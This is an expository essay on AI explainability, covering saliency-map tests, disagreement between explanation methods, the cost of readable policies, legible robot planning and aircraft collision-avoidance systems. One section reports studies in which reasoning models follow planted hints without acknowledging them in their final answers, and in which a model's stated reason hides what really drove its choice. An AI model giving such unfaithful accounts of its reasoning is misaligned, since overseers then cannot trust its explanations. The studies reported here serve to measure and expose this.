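These explanations are all difficult to test, because usually nobody knows independently why the network decided as it did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to test saliency maps without knowing this. A saliency map is any picture that highlights the pixels that mattered. Most of the methods they tested calculate the maps from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

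The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps at each stage. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from a method called GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which many people found clearer, stayed the same even when every weight was random. Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, although their positive and negative signs no longer had any relation to those in the original maps.

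They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels with over 95 percent accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as though the network had learned to recognise it. An edge detector, which does not use the network, produced very similar pictures.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images caused some of these failures. If a picture contains only one object, even an untrained network's map may reasonably highlight it. They put two images side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones. The method therefore depended on the network more than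 it had seemed to, but the objection also weakens the test, since passing it may depend on the pictures. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for its own maps.

### Different methods, different reasons

Two methods can give opposite reasons for the same decision. One simple method multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it. For the drone at 25 percent battery and 20 knots of headwind, it gives +25 to the battery and −20 to the headwind, so the battery charge appears to be a reason to continue. The battery's Shapley value is −5, which makes the same charge a reason to divert. Both results are correct, because the first method compares the charge with an empty battery and the Shapley value compares it with the average flight. An operator who saw either number without its comparison could easily misread it.

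Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They trained a neural network to reproduce COMPAS risk labels from seven facts about each defendant, then explained its predictions with six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of the seven facts were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic, where each word was an input. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

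Of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 21 had run into disagreements between explanations at work. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree about whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against refusal. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements. In 86 percent of the answers, practitioners either relied on a rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or did not know.

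Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods make different comparisons. But a designer who shows an operator the result of only one method has chosen the comparison for the operator. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree more often. That would make the explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

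### Do language models' stated reasons match what drove their answers?

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by adding something to influence its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it.

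The five hints that added text to the question changed 10,276 answers. Another language model classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, with no clear relation to their size. It also varied by hint, and was 79 percent when the hint was an answer obtained through unauthorised access but only 36 percent when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer.

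The rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. With a different scoring procedure, the overall figure was 82.6 percent. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8 percent here and 39 percent in an earlier study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints.

An operator with a few seconds would read only the final answer, so a more worrying result is that models often acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought but left it out of the answer. By a rough keyword count, they mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

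How information reaches a model can also affect whether the model mentions using it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports tests of 15 open-weight models that were given cues about a user's preferences. All 15 followed a cue without mentioning it more often when it came from a software tool than when it came in the user's message. A drone's readings would also reach a language model through tools, but they are measurements, not preferences, so the result may not apply to them.

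Planted hints show what explanations leave out, but an incomplete explanation may still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied its prediction test to 18 models on cases much like the drone's, each with a short list of facts and a yes-or-no decision. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease from the patient's age, symptoms and test results. Five other models then tried to predict its answer for a patient who differed in at most two respects, first without its explanation and then with it. Across 7,000 such pairs, the explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. This was 11 to 37 percent of the greatest possible improvement. (Going from 70 to 79 percent, for example, gains 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent.) A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other models wrote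 for the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about how it decides.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It went straight on and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. But it swerved into the men when the sexes were reversed. Most of the misleading explanations do not seem to hide prejudice, however. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex or race made almost no difference.

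Researchers have also tried to bypass a model's stated reasons by reading its intermediate values. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that translate these values into words or named features. An AI agent had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation text alone, even though the same kinds of tools had helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

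Changing the input revealed more. The model Gemma had misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the line only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names had been causing the error.

### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the network perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the network. Rudin prefers to call these explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

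Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the whole process. Scientists learn from idealised models they know are false in places, and people rely on experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgements. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that users should know where the explanation departs from the model. This condition is hard to meet for a network with hundreds of inputs, since nobody can check every combination.

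Rudin's argument applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole network, not to statements about a single case. "Would continue with headwind 15" is exactly true of the drone's network at 25 percent charge, and one run of the network confirms it. It becomes false only if the operator applies it more widely. At 20 percent charge, the drone would divert even at 15 knots, because continuing would require 25 percent. The explanation should therefore include the charge it assumes: "At 25 percent battery, would continue with a headwind of 15 knots or less."

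## Why might the need to explain make decisions worse?

Requiring a policy to be readable may make decisions worse because it rules out every policy that isn't, and the best one may be among them. A post-hoc explanation avoids this problem because it leaves the network's policy unchanged.

### The restriction argument

Let Π be the set of all policies a decision system could follow, and R the subset that a person can read. If J(π) is the average cost of following policy π, then

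min J(π) over all π in Π ≤ min J(π) over all π in R.

Every readable policy also belongs to the full set of policies, so the best policy in the full set performs at least as well as the best readable one. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, apply this argument to classifiers. They don't define interpretability, and assume only that someone can mark each model as acceptable or not without looking at the training data. The standard could be a maximum of ten rules, a tree at most three questions deep, or a panel's opinion of a network's heatmaps.

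*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that accuracy and interpretability conflict only when no accurate model is interpretable. The small network that subtracted b + 2w from 2b + w was equivalent to a readable rule, b < 10 + w, so replacing it with that rule would not reduce accuracy.

To see how large the loss can be, suppose the drone faces 16 equally likely situations, one for each combination of a 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent charge and a 0, 10, 20 or 30 knot headwind. It needs a charge of 10 percent plus 1 percent per knot of headwind, so it cannot reach its destination in six of them: at 15 percent in 10, 20 or 30 knots, at 25 percent in 20 or 30 knots, and at 35 percent in 30 knots. A needless diversion adds 1 penalty point and a failed arrival adds 10. Over the 16 situations, always diverting would add up to 10 points and never diverting to 60.

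| Divert if... | Total cost over the 16 situations |
|---|---|
| battery below 40 | 6 |
| battery below 40 and headwind above 5 | 3 |
| battery below 30 and headwind above 5, or battery below 40 and headwind above 25 | 1 |
| battery below 20 and headwind above 5, or battery below 30 and headwind above 15, or battery below 40 and headwind above 25 | 0 |
| battery minus headwind below 10 | 0 |

The first rule prevents all six failures but also diverts six flights that would have arrived, for a total of 6. Lowering its threshold to 30 percent avoids three of these diversions, but the drone then fails at 35 percent and 30 knots, and the total rises to 13. The best threshold on wind alone also gives a total of 6.

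With the wind condition added, the rule has the same conditions as R1, the drone's earlier rule. It still diverts the drone needlessly at 25 percent in 10 knots of wind and at 35 percent in 10 or 20 knots. No other single rule with two such conditions does better, because a rule that prevents the failures at 15 percent in 10 knots and at 35 percent in 30 knots must also cover every combination in between, including the three needless diversions. Missing either failure adds a penalty of 10.

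The last row shows that the loss depends on vocabulary as well as length. Three rules about battery and wind can match the ideal policy, and so can a single rule that uses the difference between them. The single rule also works outside the 16 situations. With 50 percent charge in a 45-knot headwind, the three rules let the drone continue and run out of power, while the single rule diverts it.

However, in the experiments by Lage and colleagues, a newly defined term slowed people down much more than an extra line did. A newcomer might therefore understand the three rules sooner, but an operator trained to think in terms of "battery minus headwind" would probably not need the extra time on every flight.

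Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, turn the comparison into a curve that shows the lowest loss a model can achieve within each limit on complexity. If each of the drone's rules can have two conditions, the lowest loss is 3 with a limit of one rule, 1 with two and 0 with three. A designer can use the curve to see how much allowing another rule would reduce the loss.

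The shape of the curve depends on how the designer measures complexity, and counting parts can miss what makes a model hard to follow. In an example from the same paper, a formula estimates a child's age as 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, both on standardised scales, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A reader who starts with the height term alone has an error of 1.13, but one who starts with the weight term alone has an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 from using neither. Older children generally weigh more, so the negative weight term makes sense only after the height term. The formula is much easier to follow with height first, but the number of terms is the same in either order.

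### Why a readable policy can do better on new cases

The inequality compares the best policy in each set, but a designer working from data doesn't know which policy is best. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore divide a learned model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the set, and estimation error, which is the additional error from picking a worse model because the data are limited. Restricting the set can't reduce the approximation error, but it often reduces the estimation error, because fewer models can fit the data by luck. If it reduces the estimation error by more than it raises the approximation error, the readable model does better on new cases.

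Suppose the drone's designers have one past flight for each of the 16 situations, and each record has a one in ten chance of giving the wrong outcome. A table that copies these records has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 10 for needless diversions plus 0.1 × 60 for failed arrivals, or 7 in total. An engineer who ignores the records and uses the two-condition rule has an expected penalty of 3.

With three independent records for each situation and a majority vote, the chance of a mistake falls to 0.028 and the table's expected cost to about 2, which makes the table better than the rule. The table has no approximation error in this example, so more records improve it by reducing its estimation error, but they can't improve the fixed rule, which has no estimation error.

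The same reversal can happen with real models. When there is far more data than the larger set's capacity to fit arbitrary labels requires, estimation error is small for both sets, and any remaining difference comes from approximation error. With less data, the restriction may help, although Dziugaite and colleagues show that it does not always help.

They also describe a case in which the readable model is harder to find. The drone's three rules have the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". With two inputs, an engineer can find such rules by hand. With many yes-or-no inputs, no fast algorithm can reliably learn a good formula made of three such alternatives, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. An algorithm can learn the same decisions efficiently if it is allowed to write them as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each with three parts joined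 by "or". But 200 inputs allow up to 64 million of these conditions, and nobody could read a list anywhere near that long. A designer may therefore have to settle for a poor readable policy even though a good one exists.

### Many nearly equal models: the Rashomon set

The 1950 film *Rashomon* shows four characters giving different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed its name for a common situation in data analysis, in which many different models describe the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a class whose loss on the training data is within a chosen margin θ of the lowest loss:

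L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in the Rashomon set. If the drone's designers accept a total cost of up to 3 on the 16 situations, this set includes the two-condition rule and the rules "battery minus headwind below 10" and "battery minus headwind below 14". The last two rules make the same decisions in all 16 situations but differ in others. With 38 percent charge and a 25-knot headwind, the difference is 13, so the "below 14" rule alone diverts the drone, even though the flight needs only 35 percent.

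A larger Rashomon set is more likely to include a simple model. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a complex class of 100,000 models and a simpler class drawn from it at random. If at least 1 percent of the complex models are nearly the best, a simpler class of 526 models is enough to give a 99 percent probability that its best model's loss on the data will be close to the lowest true loss in the complex class. If only 0.1 percent are nearly the best, the simpler class needs 5,156 models.

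The researchers acknowledge that readable models are not a random sample, but they also prove similar results under conditions on how well the simpler class approximates the complex one. A bigger practical problem is that the guarantee depends on the models' true losses, which nobody can observe. The researchers suggest testing indirectly by running several very different learning algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends the same rule of thumb but describes the relationship only as a correlation.

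Semenova and colleagues also tested larger classes of models, for example by allowing deeper decision trees. In all 52 data sets, the error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. Once the error has levelled off, a designer has little reason to accept the extra complexity of a larger class.

Noise in data helps explain why simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios when practitioners train models in the usual way. This may be why analysts in an example from INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* found that simple trading rules worked well on very noisy financial data.

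Rudin goes further and argues that the set of nearly equal models usually includes a simple one. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, doubt that this holds in domains such as images and language. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for these tasks, but networks that learned their own features then did much better. Crook and colleagues think this history suggests that simple models can't capture some patterns, and that people can't write down some features even of things they recognise easily.

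This is the drone's vocabulary problem on a larger scale. An engineer can easily add "battery minus headwind" to the drone's rules. But if the drone had to recognise a crowded fairground from its camera, the engineer would need to define "crowd" in terms of pixels. A rule such as "do not land on a crowd" is readable, but the drone still needs a network to identify the crowd. Rudin and those who expect a general trade-off disagree in large part about how often real tasks resemble the battery example rather than the fairground.

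### A proved price: explainable clustering

Theorists have worked out how large the loss can be in the worst case for clustering, a task that sorts data points into k groups and gives each group a centre. The k-medians version minimises the total distance from the points to their groups' centres, where each distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. The k-means version minimises the sum of the squared straight-line distances.

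Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, studied how much the clustering cost rises if a small decision tree must define the groups. Each question in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, and each of the tree's k endpoints is a group. The "price of explainability" is the cost of the best such tree divided by the cost of the best unrestricted clustering into k groups, for the data set where this ratio is largest. They proved that for two groups, the best single threshold at most doubles the k-medians cost and at most quadruples the k-means cost. For larger k, they proved that the ratio must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of k.

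Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, nearly settled the question for k-medians. They showed that the price is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(k − 1)),

which is about 3.8 for 10 groups and 6.2 for 100. They also constructed data sets on which every tree costs about ln k times the optimum, so no method can do much better in general.

Their upper bound comes from a simple algorithm. It starts with a good unrestricted clustering and repeatedly picks a random threshold from those that separate at least two centres still grouped together, until each centre is alone.

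The fractions come from a case in which a point lies at distance d from its own centre, and the k − 1 other centres lie at a much larger distance D, each in the direction of a different feature. When j of the distant centres remain, the next cut separates the point from its own centre with probability about d/(jD). The point is then assigned to a centre at distance D, so this possibility adds about d/j to its expected distance. Summing these amounts over j from 1 to k − 1 and adding the original distance d gives the formula above. The difficult part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement is worse.

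This bound is an average over random cuts. Algorithmist, an AI research agent described in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026), proved that a non-random method can also achieve it when the number of groups or features is fixed. For k-means, requiring an explainable clustering can increase the error by a larger factor. Earlier researchers had found data sets on which this factor grows at least in proportion to k, and Gupta and colleagues showed that it grows at most in proportion to k ln ln k. *SpEx* (2025) describes this upper bound as tight up to the ln ln k factor.

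A good tree may exist but be hard to find. Gupta and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a tree within about half of ln k times the cost of the best one. A standard shortcut is to label the points with a good clustering and train an ordinary decision tree to reproduce the labels, but Dasgupta and colleagues showed that this can fail badly. In their example, two large groups sit side by side and two outliers lie far above them. The ordinary tree splits the large groups first and separates the outliers, which makes its cost arbitrarily high. A better tree could have split off both outliers together. A designer who tried only the shortcut might wrongly blame the poor result on the requirement to use a tree.

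The price of explainability is often much lower on real data. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) cites experiments in which it was close to 1 on several data sets, but warns that such data may already be well separated into groups. According to *SpEx*, more expressive trees can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though they are arguably less explainable. The drone's designers make the same trade-off when they add a new quantity to a rule.

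All these ratios compare distances, so they can't be converted directly into a loss of decision quality. They do show that requiring a readable form can unavoidably worsen results, even with unlimited data.

### Doing what people expect

Even with no limit on the form of its policy, a system can also lose performance if it has to choose actions that make sense to the people watching. Suppose the drone's network diverts when b < 10 + w, but its operator has learned R1's conditions and expects a diversion whenever the battery is below 40 percent and the headwind is above 5 knots. At 35 percent and 10 knots the network continues, which looks like a mistake to the operator. To match the operator's expectations in all 16 situations, the network would have to divert needlessly in three of them, at a cost of 3. It could instead keep its policy and explain those three decisions, for example with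 "35 percent available, 20 needed".

Researchers in robot planning call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the example of a robot that takes a detour because its arm might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm expects the robot to go straight. The robot can take the straight path and risk hitting the wall, or take the detour and explain it.

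Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, measured the trade-off between efficient routes and the need to explain them in a simulated search of a damaged building. A human commander had an old map, while the robot's map showed which passages had since collapsed or opened. The robot could take its most efficient route and correct the commander's map, or take a less efficient route that needed fewer corrections. On average, the most efficient plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, intermediate plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one, and plans that already looked best on the old map had a cost of 16 and needed none.

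Avoiding explanation altogether therefore nearly tripled the cost, although the averages come from different sets of problems and are only a rough comparison. The researchers' planner chooses the plan that minimises

number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan,

where α sets how much the robot's extra costs matter compared with explanations. Treating the averages as a single problem, the cheapest plan scores 2.5, the intermediate one 1 + 3α and the fully expected one 10.5α. The planner would choose the fully expected plan if α is below about 0.13, the intermediate plan if α is between 0.13 and 0.5, and the cheapest plan above that. If a correction is expensive, for instance because the radio link is poor, the longer route may be worthwhile.

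Aircraft collision avoidance raises a similar problem, since an alert can be well chosen and still surprise the pilot.

### Showing the goal early

An observer may also want to know where a robot is going before it gets there. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call motion legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict when a robot arm reaches for one of two neighbouring objects. A straight path is efficient and predictable, but at first the arm could be heading for either object. Curving away from the wrong object makes the goal clear sooner but makes the path longer.

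Their model of the observer uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal).

The model assumes that people expect efficient motion, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as it becomes less efficient. The start of a straight reach is efficient for both objects, so it barely changes the probabilities. The start of a curved reach would be inefficient for reaching the wrong object, so the probability of the right one rises. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) scores legibility by averaging this probability over the movement, with more weight on the early part.

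In Dragan and Srinivasa's user studies, exaggerating the motion so that it departed somewhat from the expected path helped people identify the goal, but too much exaggeration confused them and made them less confident. The researchers therefore limited how unpredictable the motion could become.

How much efficiency a plan loses by being legible also depends on the surroundings. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) found that more legible plans were generally less efficient on several standard planning problems, but the loss varied by problem. Sometimes legibility and efficiency don't conflict. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) points out that in a corridor, the efficient path towards one end can't be a path towards the other, so the most predictable motion is also the most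 legible.

### The operator's time

An explanation takes time to read even if it doesn't change the system's policy. Chakraborti and colleagues represented this with a points penalty in a game where 27 participants judged whether a robot's plans were the best available. Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 each time they requested an explanation. Since a correct answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, an explanation improved a participant's expected score only if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points.

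Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan was the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the game's incentives, which encouraged caution, and partly to how hard it was for people to work out the best route themselves. Choosing an action people expect therefore doesn't spare them all the work of checking it. The planner's formula counts corrections and extra travel but not this mental effort, which the researchers say future versions should include.

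The same calculation can show when the drone should interrupt its operator. Suppose reading a message carries a penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for a needless diversion, because it takes attention away from other aircraft. A message that only prevents needless diversions is worthwhile if it prevents more than one for every ten times the operator reads it. If it prevents failed arrivals, which carry a penalty of 10, it is worthwhile if it prevents more than one for every hundred readings. This favours a longer explanation when the drone recommends continuing on a narrow margin than when it recommends diverting, as long as the operator has time to read it.

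## What happened when aircraft collision avoidance moved from written rules to optimised tables?

Engineers have built both written rules and an optimised policy for aircraft collision avoidance, which allows a direct comparison. Large airliners carry TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) as a last defence when air traffic control and the crew have both missed a conflict. TCAS II follows written rules, while its intended successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), looks up its decisions in a computer-optimised table. On an airliner, both systems issue instructions to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. The pilot, who is the operator here, keeps control of the aircraft and has a few seconds to respond.

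### How TCAS II chooses a command

Once a second, TCAS II estimates the distance, altitude and closing speed of nearby aircraft from their transponder replies. It then applies two tests, described in *Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display* (Cleveland, 2013). The first checks whether another aircraft is already too close or will reach its closest point too soon. Two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, for example, have 24 seconds left. If the aircraft fails this test, the second checks whether the vertical gap is too small or will close too soon. An aircraft that fails both tests triggers a traffic advisory, which only warns the pilot, or at tighter thresholds a resolution advisory, which is a command.

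To choose the command, TCAS projects how far apart the aircraft would pass after a climb and after a descent, and picks a direction. It then picks the least disruptive rate of climb or descent that gives enough separation (Rosenkrans, 2014, *ACAS X*).

These steps are easy to follow in English, but the specification is harder. Moss (2015), in *Using julia as a Specification Language*, shows an extract of its pseudocode that includes this line:

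`IF (ABS(ITF.VMD) LT G.ZTHR) THEN SET ZHIT`

VMD is the vertical distance at which the aircraft will pass, LT means "less than", and ZTHR is the altitude threshold. The line applies only to aircraft already within that threshold, and it records a "hit" if they will pass too close vertically. Other branches deal with aircraft that are still converging, and a later test can cancel the hit.

An engineer can work out any one line of the pseudocode, but the lines depend on each other in complicated ways. Michael Castle, an engineer working on ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a 2014 safety forum that "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode". Version 7.1 of TCAS II made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

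Pilots can't see the rules that TCAS II follows. Cleveland notes that the cockpit display emphasises how near other aircraft are, while the alerts often depend on the time to closest approach, which the display doesn't show. The thresholds also change with altitude, so a pilot used to late alerts near the ground may be puzzled by an earlier one higher up. Cleveland found no simple mnemonic that would always be right. Although TCAS II is rule-based, pilots can't predict its behaviour by following its rules. They therefore lost little transparency when a table replaced the rules, though the few engineers who understood the rules lost more.

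### How ACAS X uses costs

The designers of ACAS X described the problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each action or outcome, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A method called dynamic programming then finds the best action for every state by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, give the central equation for an early research version:

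Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′).

Jₖ(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s with k time steps left. C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability that s′ is the next state. The sum runs over every possible next state, and the minimum means the system takes the action a′ with the lowest expected cost from then on. The computer starts at k = 0, when the aircraft either have a near-collision or do not, and uses the values for each k to calculate those for k + 1.

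This version assigns a penalty of 1 to a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The penalty is 0.01 for a first alert, 0.01 for reversing it and 0.009 for strengthening it. An alert is worth giving only if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than about one percentage point. If that chance is 5 percent without an alert and 1 percent with a climb command, the expected penalties are 0.05 and 0.02, so the pilot gets the command.

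The computer does these calculations in advance and stores the results in a lookup table. A similar table for the cargo drone would have 16 rows, one for each situation. With the same penalties as before, the row for 25 percent charge and a 20-knot headwind would list a cost of 10 for continuing and 0 for diverting. Every second, ACAS X estimates its state, looks up the cost of each action and chooses the action with the lowest cost. In an example from Rosenkrans, not alerting had a cost of 0.8 and levelling off had a cost of 0.1, so the system advised levelling off. Because its sensors are imprecise, ACAS X averages the costs over several weighted estimates of where the aircraft are.

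ACAS X uses an optimised table, not a neural network. Holland and colleagues describe dynamic programming on explicit probability models, although The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes the ACAS X databases as "developed with machine learning".

The table is still hard to explain because each expected cost is an average over a huge number of possible futures and does not show which of them end badly. In one simulated encounter, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's system told the pilot to descend because descending had an expected cost of 0.044, against 0.046 for giving no instruction and 0.055 for climbing. Those numbers are the system's actual reason for the instruction, but no pilot could use them as an explanation.

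Engineers can learn more by plotting the table's decisions. Holland and colleagues plotted the chosen command for each combination of altitude difference and time remaining, with everything else fixed. In the plots for two level aircraft approaching head-on with 500 feet between them, TCAS always alerts and ACAS X never does. The difference is useful because pilots often keep a 500-foot separation by sight, and such encounters produced about half of the TCAS alerts recorded around busy American airports. But each plot covers only a small part of the policy, so engineers have to know roughly which situations to plot.

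### Tuning the table for pilots

Holland and colleagues took fifteen months and nine versions to make the table's behaviour acceptable to pilots and air traffic control. They measured safety by the risk ratio, which is the chance of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the chance without it. Across millions of simulated encounters based on American radar data, the risk ratio was 3.60 percent for TCAS and 1.48 percent for the ninth version of ACAS X. The part of the ratio due to near mid-air collisions that the system itself caused fell from 1.62 percent with TCAS to 0.81 percent with ACAS X.

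The first version was substantially safer than TCAS by this measure, but pilots would have hated it. It issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, in which a climb command becomes a descend command or vice versa. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also gave 54 percent more crossing commands, which send an aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude.

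The optimisation worked correctly, but the system chose the action with the lowest penalty each second, and the penalties did not fully reflect how confusing a change of direction is for a pilot who has just started to climb. The engineers therefore raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the commanded and current vertical speeds. As a result, the system replaced many commands to climb or descend with gentler ones, such as levelling off, which pilots often intended to do anyway.

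ACAS X issued 59 percent fewer alerts than TCAS and 65 percent fewer reversals, according to the paper's summary table. The paper's text gives 50 and 68 percent, but the table's figures seem better to use because the abstract also gives 59 percent for alerts. Crossing commands fell by 53 percent, and disruptive climb and descend commands by 28 percent. However, ACAS X strengthened its commands 6 percent more often than TCAS, because it starts with the gentlest command that should work and strengthens it if the aircraft keep converging.

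Holland and colleagues report no loss of safety from this tuning. All nine versions had much lower risk ratios than TCAS, but the paper gives the exact figure only for the last, so a small loss of safety between versions is possible. In the optimiser's model, a higher penalty on reversals can never reduce the total of the other penalties. But that model only approximates real flight, and preventing a sequence of ten reversals that fails to separate the aircraft does little harm to safety.

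The TCAS rules project each aircraft's path in a straight line, while ACAS X accounts for uncertainty about where the aircraft are and what they will do next. Nobody searched for the best rule set that could use the same information, so the fall from 3.60 to 1.48 percent does not measure how much safety is lost by keeping rules readable. The safety gain may be smaller in later versions. The Air Current reports a 20 percent lower collision risk with ACAS X, along with 65 percent fewer nuisance alerts.

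### Commands without reasons

The designers kept the pilot's side of the system almost unchanged. Rosenkrans reports that pilots will get the same commands from ACAS X as from the older system, on the same displays, and can respond using the same general training. Neither system gives a reason for a command such as "climb".

Crossing commands, such as "Maintain vertical speed, crossing, maintain", are a partial exception. They include the word "crossing" because a pilot who sees another aircraft below may think that a command to keep descending is a mistake. The word indicates that the system has accounted for the other aircraft's altitude, but it doesn't explain why crossing is safer.

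When the system gives no explanation, predictable behaviour has to partly replace one. A pilot who gets one gentle command and no reversal has less to ask about. Holland and colleagues accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first command and made that command unsafe. A pilot might see that manoeuvre on the display or through the window and understand the reversal without a message. The penalties added to the optimisation limit the system's choice of commands so that its behaviour better matches what people expect.

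Predictability is a poor substitute for an explanation when the system is wrong. If the other aircraft's altitude reading is faulty, a mistaken "descend" sounds exactly like a correct one, and a pilot who has learned that the commands are nearly always sensible will probably follow it.

### How often pilots comply

Many pilots don't follow the commands. According to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, 65 percent of pilots comply with climb commands and 70 percent with descend commands, and compliance is much lower near the ground. Cleveland cites an earlier six-month monitoring project in which only 50 to 60 percent of aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute when TCAS commanded a climb or descent of 1,500. In a safety report that Cleveland quotes, one pilot asked, "Descending into an airplane that is clearly descending?"

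The lack of reasons is only one possible cause of pilots ignoring alerts. More than 80 percent of TCAS alerts occur when the aircraft are safely and intentionally separated, so a pilot who ignores one is often right that there is no danger. The Air Current mentions studies suggesting that pilots are more likely to react when a system gives fewer nuisance alerts.

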